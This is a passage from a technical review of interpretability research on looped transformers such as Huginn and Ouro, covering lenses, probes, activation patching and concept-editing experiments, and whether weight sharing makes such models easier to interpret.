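| first shared layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

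The fourth layer's state looks meaningless through one lens and numerical through the other. Lu and colleagues suggest that this layer's output has an unusual format because it has to serve both the coda and the next loop. (Outside arithmetic, the logit lens can read the right word from Huginn, though only weakly, according to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026).)

Even a loop that has converged can fluctuate in this way, so researchers should compare the same layer across loops, as Lu and colleagues did when they looked for intermediate results.

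### Looking for 6 before 7

For this test, the researchers kept only the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They applied the logit lens after the third shared layer and the coda lens after the fourth, and tracked the ranks of both results over the 16 loops, using the unrelated word "the" as a comparison.

If Huginn worked in steps, the rank of the intermediate result, 6, should have improved before the rank of the final result, 7. Instead, both improved quickly in the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. Lu and colleagues also report that the two swapped ranks at around loop 6 in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with the final result generally ranking higher. They suggest that Huginn may use the intermediate result to re-evaluate its answer, but they did not test this.

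The early rise of the digit 6 is not good evidence that Huginn computed it. The lenses returned mostly formatting marks and words at loop 1, but many digits by loop 8. Huginn may only have narrowed its output to digits, which would raise all of them together, much as Pythia-6.9B narrowed its output to answer letters before selecting one. Comparing 6 with the word "the" can't rule this out, but comparing it with a digit that has no role in the problem, such as 8, could.

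The failure to find 6 before 7 is weak evidence too, for several reasons:

- Some of the 67 correct answers may be lucky. Picking a digit at random would give the right answer to about 10% of questions with one-digit answers.
- The lenses read only the last token's state. In a problem such as (5 + 1) + 1, Huginn could compute 6 at the closing bracket, and attention could then carry the result to the last token.
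- Each lens took one reading per loop. A loop has four layers, so Huginn could calculate both results between two readings.
- Averaging over questions can hide the order within each one if Huginn solves some of them earlier than others.

The test also required answers that fit in one token, and it did not include changing a state to see whether the answer changed too. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out step-by-step reasoning, and propose activation patching as a next step.

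### Intermediate results in small models

Small looped models trained on puzzles develop readable intermediate results. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow links between 16 nodes for up to 15 steps, but not to predict the nodes along the way. They then trained linear probes to find each node in the state just before the answer.

In models that ran four layers eight times, the nodes became decodable in order, roughly one per loop. A 32-layer model without weight sharing also solved the task, but on a four-step problem, none of the nodes after the starting one was decodable in the first 25 layers. All of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30.

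Linear probes found every node in most of the looped models on four-step problems, but the logit lens tracked every step in only one model for each loop count. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have missed a chain of steps in Huginn partly because they trained no probes. Another possible reason is that Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops, which may not have encouraged a fixed number of steps per loop.

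Even probes can miss intermediate steps. One model with 16 loops correctly answered an eight-step problem, although probes could never decode nodes 2 to 7.

Sesodia and colleagues also used activation patching, in which they copied states from a prompt with the same links but a different starting node, then let the model finish. In two of three models, copying after the second loop or later always produced the other prompt's answer, so those models do use these states. A stricter test copied states from a prompt with different links. If the state held only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the links in its own prompt, but only one of five models did. The next step therefore usually depended on more than the decoded node.

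Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, found that looped models differ in where they store intermediate results. They compared two designs on problems that apply a chain of relations to a starting entity. One kept the current entity at the position where it gives its answer, while the other stored each new entity at the position of the relation that produced it. A lens on the last position, like the one Lu and colleagues used, would miss most of the second model's intermediate results.

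Decoding an intermediate result also doesn't show that the model can still use it. In the second model, the logit lens still identified one stored entity 96.9% of the time after further loops, but a score for the model's ability to take the next step from that entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a fixed vector to the state raised the score to 0.698.

Some problems can also be solved without working out every intermediate result exactly. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks repeatedly updates a number s with

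s → (s × x + 1) mod M

where the input supplies a new multiplier x at each step. Suppose M is 50 and the next x is 10. Starting values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, so the model needs only the remainder of s after division by 5. If M is prime, no nonzero multiplier merges two values in this way. With M = 50, one design solved longer problems than any in its training even though its earlier intermediate values were only weakly readable. A missing intermediate value may therefore mean that the model found a shortcut.

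### More loops without written reasoning

Lu and colleagues also tested whether more loops could make up for the lack of written reasoning on GSM8K. They gave Huginn eight solved examples and again had it output only the final answer.

| Loops | Written reasoning | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 3.11% |
| 8 | no | 4.47% |
| 16 | no | 4.78% |
| 32 | no | 4.93% |
| 64 | no | 4.70% |
| 128 | no | 4.93% |
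| 256 | no | 4.62% |
| 64 | yes | 24.87% (strict scoring), 38.13% (flexible scoring) |

These percentages are consistent with the standard test set of 1,319 questions. If that set was used, Huginn solved 41 questions with 4 loops, 63 with 16 and 65 with 32, and its scores from 16 to 256 loops differ by at most four questions.

Extra loops clearly do not replace written reasoning in Huginn. But the comparison does not control for computation, because each token of written reasoning adds another full set of loops, and the model can use the results when it computes later tokens. Low accuracy also does not show what Huginn computes internally on the problems it does solve.

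### Answers that change from loop to loop

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026), a 30-hour research sprint for BlueDot Impact, gives a more favourable picture of what the coda lens can reveal. Von Busch developed the same lens independently and applied it to Huginn over 32 loops. When Huginn calculated 732 + 359, the top choice for the third token changed from "0" to "9" between loops 22 and 23. The correct answer is 1091, so stopping after 16 loops would have given the wrong answer. On a true-or-false logic question, the probability of the correct answer rose as the loops continued.

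These examples look like refinement, since successive loops revise an estimate of the same token. They do not reveal the steps of the calculation. In column addition, the tens digits give 3 + 5 = 8, and the carry raises this to 9. If the lens had decoded Huginn's state just before the model added the carry, it should have shown 8, but it showed 0. Von Busch also saw the word "adding" in the states for a word problem, which might describe the operation or just reflect the topic. The study is qualitative, covers a handful of prompts and includes no causal test.

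Zhu and colleagues studied how answers change in Ouro, on a larger scale. They tested whether Ouro's intermediate states help determine its answer or come after the answer is already fixed. They used Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to classify whether two questions mean the same thing. Many pairs are ambiguous, so if the intermediate states help determine the answer, it should sometimes change between loops.

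Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on Ouro 1.4B to predict the answer at the end of each loop. The probes did well on states from that loop, but could not reliably predict the answer from the state at the end of the previous loop. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons in writing, a similar probe predicted the final answer with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers take this to mean that Qwen's written reasoning has almost no effect on its answer.

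They then compared Ouro's answers after different loops on 1,000 pairs. The answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551 pairs, while those after loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361. Beyond the four loops used in training, the answers after neighbouring loops agreed on almost every pair.

Zhu and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign of faithfulness, because it shows that later loops update the decision. But with only two possible answers, even coin flips would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% suggests that Ouro's overall preference shifted between the loops. For example, if loop 2 answered "same" for 80% of pairs and loop 4 for 25%, and the two sets of answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on 35%:

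0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.35

A general shift from "same" to "different" could therefore produce this result without Ouro further processing the details of any pair. The comparison measures only agreement, so it does not show that the later answers are more accurate.

It also falls short of Zhu and colleagues' own definition of faithfulness, under which changing an intermediate state should change the final answer accordingly. They write that they used disagreement as a substitute because they could not manipulate the latent process. Wu and colleagues have since patched Ouro's attention patterns and outputs, so a direct test is possible. The disagreement also limits what an overseer could learn from Ouro's intermediate answers, because the answer at loop 2 differed from the answer at loop 4 on 64% of these pairs.

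### Training the steps to be readable

Huginn and Ouro were pretrained to predict text, with no requirement that a loop contain a particular reasoning step. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) adds such a requirement. Its method, LOTUS, places 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one block for each step of a written solution. The whole model then loops over these positions six times, updating them all in parallel.

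LOTUS applies two training losses after the last loop. One makes each position predict the matching token of the written solution, and the other trains the final answer. In use, the model answers directly from the vectors at these positions, without converting them to text. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, while the same model scored 71.5% when trained to write out its steps and 38.3% when trained to answer immediately.

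Fan and colleagues also decoded the 150 positions with the model's own output matrix and measured how often the correct token of the written solution ranked first.

| Trained on | GSM8K accuracy | Solution tokens ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| answer and steps | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| answer only | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| steps only | not given | 9.1% |

The model trained only on answers solved most of the problems, although few of its steps were readable. Its extra positions and loops evidently computed something useful that this readout did not detect, so the lack of readable steps in Huginn is not good evidence that its loops compute nothing useful. However, the measure is strict because it requires each token of one particular solution to appear in its assigned position.

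LOTUS's states also contained parts of solutions that it was not trained on. When a problem had a second valid solution, the numbers found only in that solution appeared among the top five tokens at some position 64% of the time. For example, one problem had two routes to the answer 108, and the numbers 24 and 18 from the route not used in training both appeared.

These steps are spread across positions, not across loops. The training loss applies after the last loop, when all six steps should be readable at once. When Fan and colleagues applied it after every loop, accuracy fell slightly to 68.2%. The trained model's accuracy was 22.7% after one loop, 55.0% after three and 70.0% after six. This pattern could mean that each loop improves all the steps together or that the steps depend on one another. Testing whether the answer depends on a decoded step would require activation patching.

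### Grammar

Nearly all of this evidence comes from arithmetic, logic and graph puzzles. A literature search found no study that probes the internal states of a looped language model for syntax, although such studies exist for standard models. *Derivational Probing* (2025), for example, found that BERT represents small phrases in its lower layers and gradually combines them into the structure of the whole sentence in higher layers.

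The closest result for looped models comes from a behavioural test. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained models on 100 million words and tested them on BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. A looped model beat a 48-layer standard transformer that used the same amount of computation to process text. This shows that a looped model can learn grammar well, but not how it analyses a sentence. Probes like those used on BERT could test whether a looped model combines phrases over successive loops or rebuilds the sentence's whole structure in each loop.

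## How looped models carry concepts from one loop to the next

A looped model that has worked out a concept could keep it in the state and pass it to the next loop, or work it out again in every loop. To tell which happens, researchers have to read and edit states in the middle of a loop, where the logit lens is least reliable. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. In a standard transformer, the paper identified a band of middle layers where researchers could use the lens to read concepts the model had not yet written, and where editing those concepts changed what it wrote.

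### The Jacobian lens

Take a state h at one layer and a later state, the target. The Jacobian of the target with respect to h is a matrix that gives the effect of any small change in h. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses its average:

J = E[∂h_target / ∂h]

The average runs over prompts and token positions and, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it out, includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. With the normalisation N and output matrix W used earlier, the readout is

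W N(J h)

If J is the identity, this is the logit lens. J is computed from the model's own derivatives, whereas the tuned lens's matrix is trained. The coda lens runs the model's actual layers instead of using an average, but it runs only the layers after the loop.

The lens also provides a direction for each token. If u is the token's row in the output matrix, its score before normalisation is u · (J h), which equals (Jᵀu) · h. The direction is therefore

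d = Jᵀu / ‖Jᵀu‖

Adding a multiple of a token's direction d to the state h injects the token's concept, and subtracting (h · d)d removes it. Moving the state's component from one token's direction to another's swaps the two concepts.

Averaging determines what the lens can find. Suppose that raising one coordinate of the state by 1 raises the target by 1 in every context, while raising a second coordinate by 1 raises the target by 3 in half the contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The averages are 1 and 0, so the lens misses the coordinate with the larger effect. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens responds to a direction v with strength

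‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the effect, ρ_τ its consistency across later token positions and ρ_c its consistency across contexts. The consistencies lie between 0 and 1. In the example, the second coordinate has a = 3 but ρ_c = 0. The top tokens of a readout therefore describe what a state tends to make the model say across contexts, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) puts it, and not necessarily what it will say in this one.

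The lens also misses any concept that the model represents but doesn't use, because a concept with no effect on the target has a derivative of zero. A concept that the lens doesn't find may be absent, unused, or used differently in different contexts.

### Fitting the lens to a loop

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid apply the method to Ouro-2.6B, Huginn with 16 loops, and Qwen3.6-27B, a standard 64-layer transformer. They treat every virtual layer as a separate layer, so they can calculate the derivative from any point in the computation to any later one. They always average over the same 1,000 Wikipedia passages.

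Wang and Reid first used the final state as the lens's target, as in a standard transformer. For Ouro's first three loops, this lens returned punctuation. The derivatives for different prompts are similar over a few layers but diverge over many, so they cancel when averaged. Adjusted for the width of the stream, the size of Ouro's average map was 1.24 one layer before its target and 0.13–0.3 at distances of more than one loop. Wang and Reid therefore fitted several lenses per model, with targets at the end of each of Ouro's loops and at Huginn's loops 4, 8, 12 and 16.

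The averaged map weakens with distance in Qwen too. Over 39 layers, it was too weak to predict the model's output but still carried particular concepts. A few directions evidently affect the target in the same way on most prompts, so averaging preserves them.

### The boot-shaped country

One test prompt reads "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". To answer, a model has to identify Italy, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the middle layers of Ouro's first loop, the lens showed only words close to the prompt's wording, such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and remained readable in the third and fourth.

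Other prompts took different numbers of loops. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, Paris was the top token by the end of loop 1. For 47 + 38, the state at the end of loop 2 already gave "eighty", but the middle layers did not settle on the answer until loop 4. In ordinary text, the prediction after loop 3 matched the final one for 92% of tokens.

A second version of the riddle asks which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Wang and Reid counted the layers and token positions where each concept contributed noticeably to the state. "Italy" rose from 177 places to 390 over the loops, while "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188. Huginn answered "Euro", and words for Italy appeared in only five places across the layers the lens covered. The appearance of "Italy"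 is better evidence of an intermediate step than Lu and colleagues found in Huginn's arithmetic, because "Italy" would not be expected to score highly as a next token here.

### What crosses the end of a loop in Ouro

The concept "Italy" can be read from Ouro's middle layers in both loop 2 and loop 3. If Ouro simply kept the vector for Italy between loops, the average derivative between these layers should preserve it. To test this, Wang and Reid applied that derivative to the loop 2 state and checked whether Italy could be read from the result.

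| Map | Layers apart | State cosine | Italy still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The state cosine measures how well a map carries the state as a whole. Ouro's map between loops scored higher than Qwen's but lost the concept of Italy, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss. The researchers attribute it to deep supervision, which makes Ouro convert its state into next-token format at the end of each loop and back again afterwards, as Blayney and colleagues also found.

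Wang and Reid say that the end of a loop destroys the concept and that the next loop derives it again. The test supports only the narrower claim that loop 3 does not reuse loop 2's vector through a fixed linear map. Ouro has no input injection, so whatever loop 3 uses to restore Italy must already be in the states at the end of loop 2. Those states could contain Italy in another form, or only the clues from which the model identified it.

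*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) suggests what one loop passes to the next. The study gave Ouro short texts about four people's boxes and the colours inside them, and asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", which require the model to find Bob's box and then the colour in it. Ouro-2.6B chose the right colour 65.3% of the time after loop 1 and 99.5% after loop 3, although it could answer questions about either fact alone from the start.

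The researchers then replaced only the queries at the last position in loop 1 with those from the same layers and heads in loop 3, and left the states of all earlier tokens unchanged. A query is the vector that an attention head compares with every earlier token to determine how much information to take from each. The loop 3 queries corrected 96.9% of the answers that had been wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3. Queries from a different question corrected 20.6%, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours. The figures for Ouro-1.4B were 89.8% and 23.7%.

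The new queries could contain the answer or only the identity of the box. To find out which, Mu and Wang took queries from one text and inserted them while Ouro-2.6B processed a second text, in which the same person had a different box. In 48% of cases, the model chose the colour that the second text gave for the first text's box. It chose the colour at the same line position as the first text's answer in another 34.8%, and copied the first text's answer in only 8.2%. Later loops therefore seem to look up the second fact using information about the box or the fact's position in the text.

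The result depends on the format. On questions about real passages, the transferred queries corrected 33.6% of Ouro-2.6B's selected errors, compared with 19.4% for queries from another question, but had no clear effect in Ouro-1.4B. Swapping queries between these questions also did not redirect the model to a different intermediate fact.

### Huginn's answer lasts as long as its input

Each of Huginn's lenses works only for the one or two loops before its target. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo ranked first at loops 2–3 with the lens aimed at loop 4, at loop 7 with the second lens, at loops 10–11 with the third, and at loops 14–15 with the last. The answer is therefore present early and remains readable to the end.

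The four lenses also produced a misleading trend on a prompt about the largest land animal. They found steadily more related words over the loops, but the later states happened to be fewer loops from their lenses' targets, which can raise the count even if Huginn isn't accumulating concepts. Suppose every state contains ten concepts, and a lens finds all ten from one loop away, five from two loops away and two from three. If the early states are three loops from their target and the late ones only one, the count rises from two to ten even though each state still contains ten concepts.

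Wang and Reid removed the problem by fitting a lens to the end of every loop, so that no state was more than one loop from its target. Every layer now showed some related words, whereas 32 layers had shown none with the original lenses. The number of related words was 21 in the first loop, stayed between 86 and 108 per loop in the middle loops, and rose to 343 in the coda. Researchers using this kind of lens therefore have to compare loops at equal distances from the target.

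A stable readout could mean that Huginn stores the answer or that it keeps recalculating it. Input injection would allow recalculation, and Logan explains that a loop without it can drift away from the input. The simple loop used earlier, h_(t+1) = 0.5h_t + e, shows that a state can hold steady without being stored, because the value it settles at depends on the current input e. With e = 1, it settles at 2. If e then changes to −1, the state moves through 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75 towards −2.

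To test this in Huginn, Wang and Reid weakened the injected input partway through the loops. When they multiplied it by 0.25 or less, the predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even if only the last four loops were affected. At 0.75, the prediction stayed the same for seven or eight prompts. When they removed the input from loop 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 at loop 7 to 2,749 at loop 8, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. A stored answer should have lasted longer. But Huginn never ran without its input in training, so removing it may have disrupted the computation in general rather than just the model's ability to maintain the answer.

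Swapping the input avoids most of this problem. Partway through a run on one prompt, the researchers replaced its injected input with that of a second prompt of equal length that differed in one word. The output changed to the second prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came as late as loop 12. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one was close to rank 1 within about four. Huginn's state thus has a memory of roughly two loops, and the answer persists because the model regenerates it from the input.

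The average maps fit this account. The prelude's output affected every target about equally, however many loops away, while the effect of a state inside the loop nearly vanished within four or five loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* reports that noise 50 times as large as the starting state left models with input injection largely unaffected, while noise four times as large made Ouro answer with broken or unrelated text. Models like Huginn start from random noise, so some of this robustness comes directly from their training.

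### One repeated programme or one deep network

A looped model could be one programme that runs repeatedly or a deep network that happens to reuse its weights. Wang and Reid compared the average maps from different virtual layers and found evidence for both descriptions.

| Maps compared | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Same position in different loops, each measured to the end of its own loop | 0.9991 | 0.885 |
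| Different positions relative to the end of the loop | 0.43 | 0.716 |
| Same layer in different loops, measured to the final output | not given | 0.676 |
| Any two virtual layers, measured to the final output | not given | 0.711 |

The values are cosine similarities. The maps match well across loops when each one runs to the end of its own loop. But when they all run to Ouro's final output, the maps from two runs of the same layer are no more similar than any other pair.

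The two results are compatible. Let B be the map from a layer to the end of its loop, and M the map across one complete loop. If both are the same in every loop, the map from that layer to the final output is B in the last loop, MB in the second-to-last and M²B in the third-to-last. The loops perform the same computation, but their effects on the output differ because more computation follows the earlier ones.

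In Ouro, multiplying the average maps for two parts of the computation gave almost the same result as calculating the average map for the whole directly, with cosines of 0.94–1.00. In Huginn, the cosines were only 0.25–0.84. The two results can differ because an average of products need not equal the product of the averages. For example, if two maps are both +1 on half the prompts and both −1 on the rest, their product is always 1, but each averages 0. Huginn's lower cosines suggest that the derivatives before and after the end of a loop vary together across prompts, which the separate averages miss.

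The 0.9991 figure is also limited in scope, because it compares lenses aimed at loops 8 and 12. Huginn's state has largely settled by then for most tokens, and a settled loop has the same derivatives every time. Ouro's maps likewise became more alike in later loops, reaching 0.988 between loops 3 and 4. The Huginn result means that a lens fitted to one late loop should work on another, but it doesn't show that the first few loops perform the same computation.

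### Which edits last

Readouts don't show whether a model uses the concepts they find, so Wang and Reid also edited those concepts. Like the maps that steered the graph-walk models, these edits change the state, not the weights. In the main experiment, they took questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept and swapped that concept for another. In a question about the capital of France, for example, replacing the concept of France with Japan should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo.

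Of the 192 swaps, 42% changed Qwen's answer as intended. In Ouro, the researchers edited the middle layers of one or more loops. In Huginn, they edited up to three windows, each covering the stretch in which a lens works before its target. The first three columns of numbers show successes out of 48.

| Where the swap applied | Countries | Months | Animals | All swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loops 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
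| Ouro, loop 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| Ouro, loop 3 only | not given | not given | not given | 29% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, last window only | 12 | 10 | 3 | 13% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3% |

A fourth category, numbers, never changed in either looped model. Doubling the strength of the edit reduced the success rate to 7% in Ouro and 1% in Huginn.

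Edits to a single Ouro loop failed for different reasons depending on the loop. In failed trials where the swap applied only to loop 2, later loops undid the edit. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by loop 4 as the original answer returned to first place. When the swap applied only to loop 4, the original answer was already in first place, and the new one rose only to a median rank of 11.

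For countries, editing Ouro in loop 2 alone worked 31 times and editing all three loops worked 33 times, so Wang and Reid's conclusion that an edit must continue through every remaining loop is too strong for countries. Nearly all the benefit of the longer edit came from months and animals. The lens directions for countries are also more distinct from one another than those for months, which may make a country easier to replace cleanly. The full edit also worked better overall in a version of Ouro fine-tuned for reasoning, with 35% success compared with 17% for loop 2 alone.

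In Huginn, swapping earlier windows along with the last one had no more effect than swapping only the last one. Swaps in the second-to-last window had almost no effect, which is consistent with a state that loses earlier information within about two loops and keeps receiving the original input. Huginn's low total is partly due to its limited ability, since it answered only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

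The researchers also removed concepts instead of swapping them. They first removed the one direction for the concept the question was about, and then the ten lens directions that best reconstructed each state. The table shows how many initially correct answers stayed correct.

| Where the removal applied | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
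| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Removing the direction of an unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten random token directions throughout left 88% of answers intact in Ouro and 93% in Huginn. The damage therefore depends on which directions are removed.

Ouro's later loops can replace one missing direction but not ten, so they don't recompute the concept from an untouched copy of the prompt. Huginn recovers even from losing ten if it has enough loops left, presumably because the injected input supplies the missing information. However, removing ten directions probably removes more of Ouro's state than of Huginn's, since fifty lens directions accounted for 21.5% of the variance of Ouro's states and 10.2% of Huginn's.

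### Changing a word and naming a new concept

Two further experiments gave opposite results in Huginn. In the first, the researchers replaced a concept that the model had already computed and was about to output with another. The replacement appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% in Ouro and 69% in Qwen.

In the second experiment, they injected a concept unrelated to the model's current computation, then asked the model what it was thinking of. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any injection strength. In Ouro, the injected concept was the top choice 31% of the time. The best rank in Qwen was 173. As injection strength increased, "lightning" rose from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro and from 10,533 to 189 in Qwen, but only from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

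Huginn's 98% comes from changing a word that the model is about to produce, close to the output. This is much easier than changing an earlier step, so the result does not show that Huginn's reasoning is easy to steer. When the researchers swapped the hidden intermediate concept in two-step questions, Huginn's answer followed in only 5 of 90 trials, compared with 26 in Ouro and 47 in Qwen. Without an edit, Huginn answered only 25 of those 90 questions correctly.

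Wang and Reid suggest that naming a newly injected concept requires deep supervision, since Ouro is the only one of the three models trained that way. But the models also differ in size, training data and input injection. Input injection may restore Huginn's original state before the new concept can reach the output, although this can't explain the failure in Qwen, which has no loop. A fair test would compare models that differ in only one of these ways. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) trains a series of matched models that moves from Ouro's design to Huginn's and adds input injection as a separate step. Running the same edits on such a series would show whether input injection makes the edits fade.

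## Whether weight sharing makes a model easier to interpret

A looped model can be easier to interpret in one respect and harder in another. Five criteria cover most of what researchers want:

- Number of mechanisms: how many distinct mechanisms would a full description of the model contain?
- Readout: does one way of decoding states work at every depth?
- Location: can researchers find where a particular computation happens?
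- Editing: if they change a state or a weight, does the change last and have the intended effect?
- Steps: do the intermediate states show steps that the model really uses?

The answer also depends on which unshared model the looped model is compared with. Huang and colleagues trained looped models that store 28 layers (730 million parameters) and execute 112. An unshared 28-layer model has as many weights but does a quarter of the computation, while an unshared 112-layer model does the same computation with four times as many weights (2.9 billion). The looped model could well be harder to understand than the 28-layer model and easier than the 112-layer one.

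### The argument from economy

The main argument that sharing helps has three steps:

- A looped model has fewer distinct weights than an unshared model that executes as many layers.
- Fewer distinct weights mean fewer distinct mechanisms.
- Fewer mechanisms mean a shorter explanation.

The looped model has fewer weights than the 112-layer model by design, but it has as many as the 28-layer model, which uses each weight only once per token.

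A model can have fewer weights without having fewer mechanisms. *Looped Transformers with Source-Centered State Evolution* (2026) points out that a deep unshared transformer can specialise each layer for its depth, while a shared block must learn a single transition rule that works in every loop. This supports the argument that weight sharing makes a model easier to interpret, but a single rule can contain several operations. The graph-walk block that Wu and colleagues studied moved one node, two nodes or none, depending on the state it received. A block that fits several functions into the same weights may be harder to describe than several layers with one function each.

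When a looped model has a mixture of experts, its loops can use different parts of the shared weights. In Huang and colleagues' version, each layer has 25 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router selects two of them for each token. For the same token and layer, the router's first choice changed between neighbouring loops 49.4% of the time. Independent random choices would change 96% of the time, so the routing is partly stable.

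To test whether the changes matter, the researchers made loops 2–8 reuse the experts from loop 1. Accuracy fell on all six benchmarks, by 11.2 points on MMLU but only 1.0 on COPA, a small test of cause and effect. Some of the loss may come from running the model in a way it wasn't trained to run. Still, a stored layer in this model is a collection of mechanisms, and each loop uses a different selection of them.

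Interpretability also depends on how densely the weights connect neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the part needed for a simple task. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that match natural concepts, with a few understandable connections between them. Weight sharing leaves each neuron in the shared block as densely connected as before, and the model uses it at several depths instead of one.

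Even if a looped model has fewer mechanisms, an explanation of a particular answer may be no shorter. Each state in Huang and colleagues' dense models has 1,536 coordinates. If we count only the state after each layer, the looped model and the 112-layer model both produce 112 × 1,536 = 172,032 numbers per token, compared with 43,008 in the 28-layer model. To explain an answer, a researcher has to find out which of these numbers mattered, and weight sharing doesn't reduce how many there are.

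### When one mechanism explains every loop

The economy argument has a good reply to these objections: once researchers understand a mechanism, they may be able to reuse the explanation in every loop. Direct connections between layers show how much work this could save. How strongly one layer's output affects another layer's input depends on the weights that write the output and the weights that read it. In an unshared stack of 112 layers, the number of pairs in which an earlier layer can feed a later one is

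112 × 111 / 2 = 6,216

and each pair has its own combination of weights. If a stack of 28 layers runs four times, any stored layer can feed any other, or itself in a later loop, but there are only

28 × 28 = 784

combinations. This assumes that the state passes from loop to loop unchanged apart from rescaling. An adapter between loops would make the combination depend on how many loops separate the two layers.

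The reply works if a mechanism receives the same kind of input in every loop and its output is used in the same way. The evidence for this is best in models that settle as the loops repeat. Blayney and colleagues proved that each layer's attention pattern also stops changing in these models, so a description of one late loop covers the others. This saves the most effort on the late loops, but they mostly repeat a finished computation and have little left to explain.

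The small models that Zhang and colleagues trained on reordering tasks are a better example. Before the state settles, their loops apply a similar operation to new positions, so the same explanation covers multiple loops that do useful work.

If the operation depends on the state, the explanation must also cover how. The explanation could still be shorter than an account of 112 separate layers. For a model like Ouro, whose state keeps drifting, researchers would have to check the explanation loop by loop. They could describe a mechanism in one loop, predict what it does in another, and test the prediction by activation patching.

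### Readouts and edits in three models

Few studies run the same interpretability tests on looped and unshared models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* does so for the looped models Ouro and Huginn and the unshared Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives some of its results.

| Measure | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-computation states where the logit lens gives the model's next token | at most 9% | 1–7% | 15–25% |
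| Correct answers that survive removal of the concept in the question | 72% | 71% | 61% |
| Correct answers that survive removal of the answer's own direction | 53% | 19% | 0% |

Huginn is the most evenly readable of the three models, because the logit lens works about equally well in every loop, though weakly. Wang and Reid think this is because Huginn was trained with a random number of loops, which forced the same output matrix to work with states from many depths. Ouro is hard to read in the middle of a loop, but at the ends of loops, where it was supervised in training, the lens gives the right token 64–71% of the time. The training objective probably explains the results for both models, and a model without weight sharing could have a similar objective.

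Weight sharing seems to reduce the work of building a readout. The tuned lens needs a separately trained map for every layer of an unshared model, whereas a Jacobian lens from one of Huginn's late loops can be reused in another. The lens can only be reused at the same layer in different loops, since neighbouring layers of Huginn's block can need different lenses.

The editing results show no advantage for looping. Ouro came close to Qwen on concept swaps only when the researchers repeated the edit in every remaining loop. Removing the answer's direction did the most damage in Huginn, and Wang and Reid attribute this to Huginn's states being closer to the format of output tokens.

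Edits can also interfere with one another. Wu and colleagues applied their one-node map and then their two-node map to a graph-walk model, which should have advanced it three nodes. This worked 65.3% of the time, and the reverse order worked 74.5% of the time. They did not test a model without weight sharing, so looping may not be the cause of the interference.

Changing the weights is less targeted in a looped model, because each change affects every loop. That helps if the aim is to remove a behaviour wherever it occurs, but is a problem if the same weights do something else in other loops.

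### Finding a computation and its steps

In an unshared model, a layer's number identifies both its weights and when they run. In a looped model, a researcher who has found the right layer still has to find the right loop. On the letter-passing task, for example, attention patterns from 16 of Ouro's heads restored the answer only if they came from the right loop.

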